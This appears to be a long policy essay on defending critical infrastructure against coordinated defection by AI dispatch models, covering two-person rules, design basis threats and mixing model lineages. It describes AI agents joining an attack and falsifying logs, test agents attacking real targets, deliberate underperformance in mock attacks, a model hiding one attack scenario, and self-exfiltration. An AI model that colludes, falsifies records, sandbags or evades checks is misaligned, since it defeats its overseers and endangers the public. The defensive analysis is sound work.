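Field crews can repair damage only after a dispatch unit has caused it, but a grid company could try to prevent the damage by requiring a second party to approve commands before the equipment responds. Armed forces and banks have long applied such rules to people, so that a traitor can't do serious harm without an accomplice. If the approver runs on the same model as the dispatch unit, it may already be an accomplice.

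### Nuclear weapons and company accounts

The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes the best-known example. In American missile silos, a launch requires turning two keys within a short time of each other, and the keys are too far apart for one person to do this.

The rule also covers routine work. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units that handle nuclear weapons to mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. It is a violation for someone to be alone there with a chance to tamper with a weapon, even if they do nothing.

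Both members of a two-person team must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and step in to stop it. Both must also have passed a reliability screening. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and neither can somebody inside the zone and a guard who controls entry to it.

Accountants get a similar effect by dividing a job between people, which they call separation of duties. In the usual form, described in the security company UpGuard's guide *AC-5*, one person can't both initiate and approve a sensitive transaction. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the principle to computers in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, where the staff who control access to a system should not also run its audits. The catalogue also includes dual authorisation, in which a command runs only after two authorised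 people approve it. NIST advises organisations to rotate these approvers to make collusion less likely.

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, states the underlying assumption that two or more people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule in 2013, after the system administrator Edward Snowden leaked its secrets. Its chief, Keith Alexander, said administrators could now access or move key information only with a colleague present, and that entering the server rooms took two people. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, called the rule effective but expensive, and noted that the Navy had adopted one for encryption keys after one of its officers, John Walker, sold some to the Soviet Union.

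The NSA was slow to put the rule into practice. Alexander said some 15,000 sites needed fixing, and Defense One (2019) reported that six years later the NSA's inspector general still found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. Nick P, a reader of Schneier's post, pointed out that two launch officers need to cooperate only for a moment, while two administrators who work side by side for hours may come to trust each other and stop checking.

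### The arithmetic of a joint betrayal

Suppose each of two parties would betray the organisation with probability p. If they decide independently, both betray it with probability p². If their decisions have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the probability becomes

P(both betray) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation, which for two yes-or-no events that each have probability p is (P(both) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p)). The table uses p = 0.001.

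| Correlation ρ | Chance that both betray |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a joint betrayal 11 times as likely as it would be under independence. Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the chance that the second party is a traitor if the first one is. When p is small, this is almost exactly ρ. A grid company choosing an approver for a dispatch unit should therefore ask how likely the approver is to be disloyal when the unit is. If the two are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 100%, and the second copy adds no protection against betrayal.

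A two-person rule also makes harmful refusals more likely, because either party can block the other. With p = 0.001 and independent decisions, the chance that at least one refuses to cooperate is about one in 500, double the chance for a single party. A hostile approver could hold up commands that would restore power. The rule also can't stop a dispatch unit from causing a blackout by failing to start a power station, because there is no command to approve.

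NIST tells organisations to weigh this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response. The Air Force lets people depart from its two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens lives or the security of a weapon. A grid company would probably need a similar exception, but a unit that wanted to act alone could wait for an emergency, such as a heatwave, and use the exception then.

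### How often people collude

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, two acted together in 18%, and three or more in 31%. The median loss was $55,000 with one culprit, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE thinks groups steal more partly because they can get round controls that would stop one person.

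If each employee in a pair betrayed their employer independently with p = 0.001, pairs with one traitor would outnumber pairs with two by about 2,000 to one. The real ratio is far lower, because people recruit each other. But the figures can't be turned into a value for ρ. They cover only detected frauds. Many of the accomplices were suppliers or customers, so the conspirators would never have been each other's approvers. And if separation of duties works, it stops most people who would have stolen alone, so a large share of the remaining cases should involve collusion.

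*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, and none said the same of several insiders working together.

Two of their cases show how a pair can fail together. In 1984, two bodyguards assassinated the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, months after she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Both guards were Sikhs and had the same grievance, though one was a long-serving favourite of hers and the other was new.

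In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The robbers kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. The same threat worked on both managers, so neither had to be disloyal or to trust the other. Two copies of a model have a similar weakness, since a message that manipulates one will probably manipulate the other.

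### What deters a human conspirator

People who want an accomplice have to ask somebody, and asking risks exposing the plot. If one colleague in ten would join and the other nine would report it, a plotter who asks one at random gets caught nine times out of ten.

A dispatch unit that shares its weights with its approver faces much less risk. Its own willingness to defect is evidence that the approver is willing too, and it may not need to ask. It can submit the harmful command, and a disloyal approver can recognise the opportunity and approve the command. If the approver is loyal, it rejects what looks like an ordinary mistake. The company could make this riskier by having people investigate every rejected command.

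Human conspirators also fear exposure by others. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. But colleagues don't always report warning signs. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants before his arrest in Yemen for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Mobley had called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels", and apparently none of his fellow union members reported it.

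Two copies that are both disloyal have no reason to report each other, but people or independent instruments could still expose them. Investigators would have fewer warning signs than in a human case. In 84% of ACFE's cases the culprit showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means, which a dispatch unit wouldn't show because it has no salary.

The third deterrent is that people have different loyalties. A conspirator may have a family to protect, feel guilty, or confess in return for a lighter sentence. Copies of one model share their training, so they are less likely to differ in this way. Their goals could still conflict, but a grid company can't count on that because it has no reliable way to find out what those goals are.

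The usual precautions against collusion are also much weaker when both parties are copies of the same model. Rotation works by breaking up relationships, but replacing one copy with another leaves the same pair. Screening two copies is almost the same as running one test twice, rather than the two separate tests that two people would get. The Air Force won't let two people with interim certification watch each other. By the same reasoning, a grid company shouldn't pair two units when the same doubt applies to both.

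NIST already sets a stricter standard for filters that screen data passing between networks of different security levels. It counts two filters as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries, such as image libraries from two vendors. Two copies of one model would fail that test. Two models that different vendors adapted from the same base might pass a careless version of the test that checked only for different vendors.

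### Investigators who relied on a participant

Auditors need independence as much as approvers do. Bunn and Sagan describe Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia. He searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, had a harder version of this problem. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. Teams of Sol agents searched the transcripts, picked out passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but had to defer substantially to the agents.

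Wijk and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" that Sol lied or deliberately misled them in some of its analysis. Sol had cooperated in the attack knowing it was unwanted, and reading about agents that colluded might have made Sol more likely to think of colluding. The researchers did not notice any lies, but they weren't confident that they would have.

The investigators did notice that Sol was biased. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. It also made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. These habits make an auditor less reliable even if it is perfectly loyal.

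The records were not fully reliable either. Some agents had found ways to falsify the log of commands they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Subtler ones would have been harder to spot, and Sol did most of the searching.

This case shows how careful people can end up with an auditor that is a copy of a suspect, though it isn't evidence that Sol protected the other agents. There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, and Wijk and colleagues thought a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the analysis, but OpenAI would then have had to show confidential transcripts to a competitor's system. After a blackout, a grid company might face the same choice with less time to decide.

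### A person as the second party

Pairing each dispatch unit with a person avoids the problem of copies, and software companies already have experience with this arrangement. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, asks its user for permission before taking certain actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic said this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* gives a later approval rate of 97%, which it attributes to an Anthropic announcement.

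High approval rates alone prove little, because most requests are harmless. In a controlled study described by the programmer Simon Willison, 1,053 paid developers who did not know what was being tested each met the same harmful action, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of these actions.

Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default, so it had some interest in the comparison. Paid testers may also take less care than people who are protecting their own work. Still, the gap seems too wide for both effects together to explain. The 89% should not reassure a grid company that plans to check its dispatch model with a copy of it, because for a model, catching mistakes and dangerous commands in coding sessions is very different from catching a copy of itself that is trying to cause harm.

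The study gives a rough idea of how much protection a person adds. If a dispatch unit has a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting and the person approves 86.4% of harmful commands, a harmful command gets through about once in 1,160 times, barely better than the one in 1,000 for two copies of the same model. The person helps more if the attack takes several steps. If it needs ten harmful commands and the person has an independent chance of refusing each one, all ten get through only 23% of the time. But a person who has stopped reading the requests will probably approve all ten.

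People become more careful when something looks wrong. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes an experiment in which participants decided which personal data a simulated assistant could use. About 95% allowed automatic sharing at least once. When the assistant asked for data it didn't need, the proportion who chose to always share fell from about 83% to 74%. A dispatch unit that has worked for six years without a mistake would give its approver no such warning.

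The table compares the possible pairs, assuming that each model or person has a one-in-1,000 chance of betraying the company.

| Pair | What could make both fail | Chance that a harmful command gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | A single decision to defect | 1 in 1,000 |
| Models of two lineages | Similar training, or cooperation between them | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, depending on ρ |
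| A model and a person | The person approves without checking | About 1 in 1,160 at the study's approval rate |
| Two people | Recruitment, a shared grievance or coercion | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 if both check carefully |

A grid operator with training and separate instruments should do better than the developers in the study. An operator who sees only a summary written by another copy of the dispatch model could do worse, because the model would control both the request and the evidence for it.

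Two people are probably the safest pair of approvers for a few dangerous commands, such as disabling protective relays, but they are too slow for ordinary dispatch. A unit that sends one instruction a minute sends 1,440 a day, and nobody could examine each one properly. NIST lets an organisation choose which commands need two approvals. A company could reserve the rule for perhaps ten a day, but a defecting unit would then try to do damage with the other 1,430.

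## Design basis threats: specifying the adversary

A grid company that decides which ten commands a day need two approvals is making assumptions about its attacker, such as how many units would take part and what they could reach. Nuclear regulators put such assumptions in writing as a design basis threat, which describes the adversary a facility must be able to withstand. The facility's owner plans its guards, barriers and computer defences to match. The N-1 rule does something similar for accidents by specifying which losses a grid must survive.

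### The American rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to destroy. They may enter as one group at one point, or as several groups or individuals at different points. They carry automatic weapons and explosives. People inside the plant may help them by giving information or by disabling alarms and joining the attack. The rule also lists vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat, and a cyberattack, which it does not describe further.

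The public version doesn't give the number of attackers. The NRC says in *Design Basis Threat*, the notice explaining the 2007 revision, that it withholds the number for security reasons. Only people with clearance and a need to know can read the documents that describe the attackers in more detail.

The NRC based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. It also studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on guarded facilities. Some members of the public wanted a number comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that official reports disagreed about whether that day's hijackings were one attack or four.

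The NRC's design basis threat includes tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. It does not try to cover the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. A regulator that applied this test strictly to AI would leave out coordinated defection until AI systems had attempted something like it.

### From threat assessment to mock attack

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to write these descriptions. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, published in 2021, sets out a cycle of five steps:

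1. The government decides which agencies and companies are responsible for what.
2. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators assess who might attack, why, and with what abilities.
3. They select the credible adversaries, group them into types, adjust for cost and policy, and write the design basis threat.
4. The regulator gives it to facility owners, who work out specific attack scenarios and design their protection against them.
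5. The agencies review the assessment and the threat, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a major event.

The IAEA recommends that analysts not dismiss an adversary because existing defences would stop it, since an owner might later remove those defences. Analysts should also be cautious about dismissing a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive. And they should not exaggerate the threat by combining the most extreme features of different adversaries into one that could not exist.

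American law also requires a mock attack on each nuclear plant at least once every three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* reports that the NRC carried out 23 of these inspections in 2012, and 11 found deficiencies, mostly minor. In one exercise, the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete set of vital components in simulation, revealing a weakness that the plant's approved security plan had not.

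### Who answers for a larger attack

No owner can prepare for every adversary, so the IAEA advises governments to set a threshold of attacker strength. The owner is responsible for defending against attackers below it, and the state has the main responsibility for stronger ones, though the owner may still have to help.

The United States has drawn such a line since 1967, when it decided that nuclear plants need not defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States", such as a foreign army. In 2003, the NRC described its strengthened design basis threat as the largest that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. The NRC later excluded attacks from the air because stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, but plants still had to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

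A similar line for AI might make a grid company responsible for defending against defection by its own dispatch units, and the government responsible if units in every region defected together. But a nuclear plant's operators can expect help from soldiers whom the attackers do not control. In the hypothetical country, AI systems also plan the army's fuel movements, and they may belong to the same lineage as the dispatch units. Before accepting responsibility for the larger attack, the government would therefore have to establish which of its forces could operate without that lineage.

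### Cost, secrecy and age

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised its design basis threat after September 11. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) criticised the process more than the result. The number of attackers and other key elements generally matched what the NRC's threat specialists had first recommended, but the staff changed some recommendations after the nuclear industry objected, for instance to including certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO replied that the process still made it look as though the NRC had considered what the industry found feasible to defend against, rather than the threat itself. The watchdog group POGO was blunter, telling Congress that the industry could lobby the NRC's security staff to lower their recommendations (*Testimony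 of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

The IAEA's guidance lets governments assume a weaker adversary after weighing costs against benefits. GAO objected to mixing this judgement with the threat assessment. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's views, so that the commissioners could see an independent assessment before they weighed the expense. The NRC then decided that its threat staff would gather those views only at a later stage, and GAO lists the recommendation as implemented. A regulator of AI systems would need the same separation, because the companies that know most about what the models can do also sell them.

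Secrecy makes such influence hard to detect. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), GAO also found that the NRC had no reviewable criteria for departing from its staff's recommendations, which made its decisions less transparent. In January 2009, the commissioners reportedly rejected, in a 2–2 vote, a staff proposal to assume more capable attackers. Critics contend that the design basis threat omits weapons that terrorists use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, but the public can't check because the details are classified. The NRC replies that it publishes the general types of attack and asks law enforcement and intelligence agencies to review the rest, though those reviewers are also part of the government.

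A written description of a threat also gets out of date. The NRC took more than 19 months after September 11 to order plants to defend against a stronger adversary, and over five and a half years to put a revised threat description into its rules. It ordered other protective measures in the meantime. The NRC says it has reviewed threats regularly since 1979, and that it can update the restricted documents without changing the rule.

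Even so, the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in June 2026 that its security rules had for too long "reflected the threats and technologies of the past", according to the NRC. The commission was proposing a large revision, which NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Twenty years after GAO's report, cost is still in dispute. The NRC says plants would remain protected against credible threats, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is simply to save owners money.

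### A sample statement for AI defection

A regulator could apply the nuclear method to AI defection without being certain about motives. The IAEA recommends considering a design basis threat, even for less dangerous facilities, when an adversary is highly capable and its intentions are unknown. It also provides a blank form with lines for the number of attackers, their inside help and their software tools. The table adapts this idea to the hypothetical region. It is an unofficial illustration, and most of its values are assumptions.

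| Attribute | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Share of critical roles held by one lineage | 60% nationally, including every dispatch unit |
| Number of instances | 10,000, all taking part |
| Channels between them | Any shared service that stores text; if operators cut these, a public event that all the instances notice |
| Credentials held | Everything that ordinary dispatch requires, including control of circuit breakers, but no physical keys |
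| Preparation time | Six years of normal work, with no break-in to detect |
| Knowledge of recovery plans | Complete, except for plans that exist only on paper |
| Ability to break into systems it does not run | 100 well-secured company networks at once, each within 16 hours, if nobody is defending them |

Each value affects the design. The adversary has valid credentials, so the company can't rely on keeping intruders out. The adversary also knows the recovery plans, so field crews need at least one restart procedure that no AI system has read. Fixing all the values also lets the company compare proposed mixes of models against the same adversary.

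Assuming that all 10,000 instances take part is more pessimistic than the evidence suggests, since most of the agents OpenAI had launched never joined the attack on Hugging Face. The assumption still seems sensible, because an operator can't tell in advance which instances would stay loyal. Past cyberattacks could help set some of the other values.

### Measured ability to break into networks

The last line of the table is the best supported. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every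 run they completed. The figures in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At the median cost, attacking 100 such networks would cost about $17,000. The model succeeded in all 12 runs but might still fail sometimes, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get the same result about one time in 20. A group of defecting systems could make up for failures by trying again or by attacking more networks than it needed.

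Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test conditions favoured the models: their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a customer could do with the public version. The conditions are less of a problem for a threat statement about defection, because a dispatch unit starts with access of its own, and in the hypothetical country the security team may be more copies of the same model. The missing safeguards matter more if they included a separate monitor that would have stopped the model than if they consisted only of training it to refuse, since a disloyal model might ignore that training.

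Zero Energy simulates a company's network, so it is less direct evidence about protective relays or safety controllers on a separate network. But other results suggest a wide range of abilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. The IAEA's form also has a line for whether the adversary can tamper with supplies before they arrive. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A fuller statement for AI should probably have "yes" on that line.

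### Other ways to grade attackers

Existing scales for grading attackers capture only part of this adversary. The best known comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposes five security levels for AI developers that want to keep thieves from copying their models. It defines each level by the attacker that level should probably stop, and describes that attacker by the number of people, the time and the money a comparable operation would need.

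| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
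| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

People, time and money tend to increase together for human attackers, but not for AI systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took less time and money than RAND allows its weakest attacker, while the 10,000 instances in the sample statement outnumber the people RAND allows its strongest. An assessor would therefore have to grade a model by the human team whose work it could match, rather than by what it costs to run.

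The levels also address a different threat, the theft of model weights. A thief needs a way in and a way to carry a large file out, but a dispatch unit trying to black out a region needs neither. A developer could reach level 5 and prevent all theft of its model's weights without making the model any less likely to defect.

OpenAI grades its own models by capability, and GPT-6 Astra is the first it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that such a model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. This grade would help fill in the last line of the sample statement, but it doesn't cover how many copies a country uses, what credentials they hold or whether they can communicate, which depend on the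 customers.

### An adversary that improves, writes and takes tests

The IAEA's cycle suits human adversaries, whose abilities usually change slowly enough for a yearly review. The UK institute measures AI hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports its February 2026 estimate that the horizon for 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Between two reviews, the horizon would then grow by a factor of

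2^(months between reviews ÷ 4.7)

The length of task an adversary can complete would grow by a factor of about 6 before a review at 12 months and 14 before one at 18 months. If the threat statement assumed eight-hour tasks, the adversary could complete tasks of about 47 or 114 hours by the time of the review. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded this trend, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this might be a single jump rather than a lasting change.

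The IAEA's guidance suggests that owners of new facilities prepare for a stronger adversary than they currently face, since adding protection later may cost more, and that they agree in advance on extra measures for each higher level of threat. A grid company could do both, and could also review its threat statement before every model upgrade, because an upgrade changes both the outside attackers and the dispatch unit. It would have to be willing to postpone the upgrade if its defences were not ready.

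A harder problem is that the adversary may have helped to write the defences. Under the IAEA's method, owners turn the threat into specific attack scenarios and design against those. Suppose a company asks its dispatch model for every serious way to black out the region, and a disloyal model lists 49 of the 50 it knows. If the company blocks all 49, an attacker who picks one of the 50 at random succeeds 2% of the time, but the model succeeds every time because it knows which one it left out. Keeping the list secret would not help if the model can read it, and would shut out independent experts who might notice the gap. The company should therefore have people write the scenarios, ideally with help from an unrelated model, and keep them on paper or on computers that the dispatch model can't reach.

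Mock attacks are also harder to interpret when the attacker is an AI model. In a nuclear exercise, the people playing the attackers are supposed to try their best. A company could ask a copy of its dispatch model to attack a replica of the grid, but a disloyal copy might fail on purpose so that the company leaves a weakness in place. A successful attack shows that the model has at least that much ability, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Neither result shows whether the model would attack without being asked.

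The tests can be dangerous too. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents being tested, which had open internet access and were running with some safety filters disabled, had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A grid company would have to cut the replica off from the real grid and the internet before letting a model attack it.

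Human testers could play the dispatch unit instead, using its credentials and its copy of the recovery plan. They would have no reason to fail on purpose, and they would be easier to stop. But they could not issue thousands of commands at once or match the unit's six years of experience with the grid, so a region that survived their attack might still lose power if the real dispatch units attacked.

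## Giving critical roles to different model lineages

In the sample threat statement, one lineage holds 60% of the country's critical roles, including every dispatch unit. A government could lower that share by giving some roles to models of other lineages, so that no lineage could take down everything by defecting alone. Whether this makes the country safer depends mainly on how many lineages an attack needs.

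### Who has proposed it

In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) warned that relying on a few AI companies could leave a government with a "cognitive monoculture". Under the proposed remedy, "ensemble governance", officials would compare the outputs of several different models before making an important decision, and a person would remain accountable for the decision. The rules would be strictest for national security, the courts and essential infrastructure.

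As a precedent, prue cites the US Department of Defense, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic component. That policy protected the military if one factory closed, but two factories making the same chip would both reproduce any mistake in its design. Most of prue's worries are also about mistakes, such as several governments' models misreading a minor military drill as preparation for war. More briefly, prue discusses deliberate betrayal, citing an essay on AI-enabled coups that describes small groups building "secret loyalties" into models.

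The US government has adopted part of the idea. In June 2026, President Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change a model without the government's approval. These measures protect against suppliers, and the memorandum doesn't require the vendors' models to come from different lineages.

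The version of this idea closest to the problem of defection is Cleo Nardo's *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025). Nardo considers whether an organisation should run only the AI model it trusts most or a mixture of models, when any of them might be scheming, meaning that it hides its aims and works against the people overseeing it. Nardo favours a mixture if a loyal minority could save the organisation from a disloyal majority, and only the most trusted model if a disloyal minority could ruin the organisation despite a loyal majority.

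### How many lineages an attack needs

Suppose a country divides its critical roles among k lineages. Each has a probability q of defecting for reasons of its own. There is also a probability c that some shared cause, such as poisoned training data or a training method that fails everywhere, turns all of them at once. If an attack works only when every lineage joins, its probability is

P(all defect) = c + (1 − c)qᵏ

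Either the shared cause strikes, or it doesn't and all k lineages happen to defect separately. If any one lineage can carry out the attack, the probability is

P(at least one defects) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵏ

The country then escapes only if the shared cause doesn't strike and every lineage stays loyal. The table uses q = 5% and c = 1% as illustrative values, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Lineages | All must join | Any one is enough |
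|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40.7% |

Using four lineages therefore either cuts the risk to a sixth or more than triples it, depending on the attack. Many attacks fall between these two cases. If any three of the four lineages are enough, the second term of the first formula becomes (1 − c)(4q³(1 − q) + q⁴) and the risk is 1.05%, almost as low as when all four must join. If any two are enough, the risk is 2.4%.

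If a defection succeeds only when every lineage joins, the second lineage provides nearly all the benefit. Once qᵏ is small, a tenth lineage makes no visible difference, because the risk can't fall below c, which acts like the shared-cause term in the beta-factor model. With four lineages, halving q leaves the risk at 1.0%, while halving c reduces it to 0.5%. If any one lineage is enough for a defection to succeed, halving q helps more. It reduces the risk from 19.4% to 10.5%, while halving c reduces it only to 19.0%.

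The second lineage doesn't have to be especially trustworthy. Suppose a government pairs its usual model, which has a 5% chance of defecting for its own reasons, with one that has a 20% chance. The risk falls from 6.0% to 2.0% if both models must join for a defection to succeed, but rises to 24.8% if either is enough.

Nardo's *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* (2026) generalises this by treating danger as proportional to some power of the share of models that are scheming. With a power of 5, a population in which half the models are scheming is only 3% as dangerous as one in which all are, so a mixture helps. With a power of ½, it is 71% as dangerous, and a mixture makes things worse. An example in the 2025 post has ten kinds of model and a 20% chance that a shared cause turns them all into schemers. Using only the most trusted model carries a 26% chance of catastrophe, and the best mixture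 reduces this to about 20%, almost all of it from the shared cause.

Nardo thinks one loyal model is more likely to be enough to prevent a catastrophe than one disloyal model is to be enough to cause one. The posts support this by listing ways each could happen, not with data. A loyal model could point out backdoors, preserve evidence or show people how the other models signal to each other. A disloyal one could leak secrets, copy itself to outside servers or spoil research by corrupting perhaps 5% of it. In a power grid, whether one model is enough depends partly on engineering, because the company decides which switches each model can access.

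Some researchers want AI systems to differ in their aims as well as their origins. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, from King's College London, describes a proposal to have systems with different goals and values restrain one another, because the researchers think perfect alignment is impossible. This might lower c, but systems that are only partly aligned by design would probably have a higher q. That trade-off could be good where every system must join in to cause harm, and very bad where any one system can do the damage alone.

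### Dividing a role by area

The simplest layout divides one role geographically. If four lineages each dispatch power to a quarter of the country, all four must defect to cause a nationwide blackout. The chance of that is 1.0%, compared with 6.0% under one lineage. But the chance that at least one quarter loses power rises to 19.4%. The average share of the country that loses power is about 6% in both cases, because each quarter's dispatcher is as likely to defect as before.

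This is still a good trade-off for dispatch, because a quarter that keeps its power can help restart the others and keep supplying them with goods. It also suits freight and payments if customers of a failed network can switch to another. The benefit disappears if a collapse in one quarter spreads to the rest, so the boundaries between quarters need relays that none of the models control.

Dividing work at random within one area helps much less. In a comment on *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, a reader compares two organisations. The first uses a single model, which has a 50% chance of being disloyal. A disloyal model would steal its own weights 30% of the time, so the risk is 15%. The second organisation gives a random half of its work to a loyal model and the other half to a disloyal one. This halves the disloyal model's opportunities, but the reader suspects that matters very little, because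 a model that waits needs only one good opportunity. Having the loyal model check the disloyal one's work helps more, though the reader is unsure this would halve the risk.

### Voting on commands

Alternatively, several lineages could check each command, and the equipment would act only if enough of them approved. As with a two-person rule, this makes harmful commands harder to issue but necessary ones easier to block. If a command needs approval from m of n lineages, m defecting lineages can issue a harmful command, and n − m + 1 can block a necessary one. The table uses the same values of q and c and assumes that loyal lineages always vote correctly.

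| Approvals required | Defectors can issue harmful commands | Defectors can block necessary commands |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage decides | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Both of two | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Two of three | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| All of three | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| Three of four | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Requiring two of three lineages to agree makes sense for ordinary dispatch, where refusing to start a power station can be as damaging as shutting one down. Unanimity suits commands that can safely wait, such as disabling a protective relay for maintenance. A military commander might likewise want unanimity before a weapon fires but not before a fuel convoy leaves. In every case, the lineages must be unable to alter the device that counts the votes. Each must also get its measurements separately, because one false reading shared by all three could lead them to approve a disastrous command even if none has defected.

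### Separate lineages for operation, monitoring and restoration

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory instead proposes separating functions, an approach the paper calls "engineered heterogeneity". One model proposes a change, and a second criticises it using the original evidence. A gate holds sensitive actions for further approval, and the component that carries out the change can access only a limited workspace. An auditor later checks the whole record for a gradual expansion of authority that no single step would reveal.

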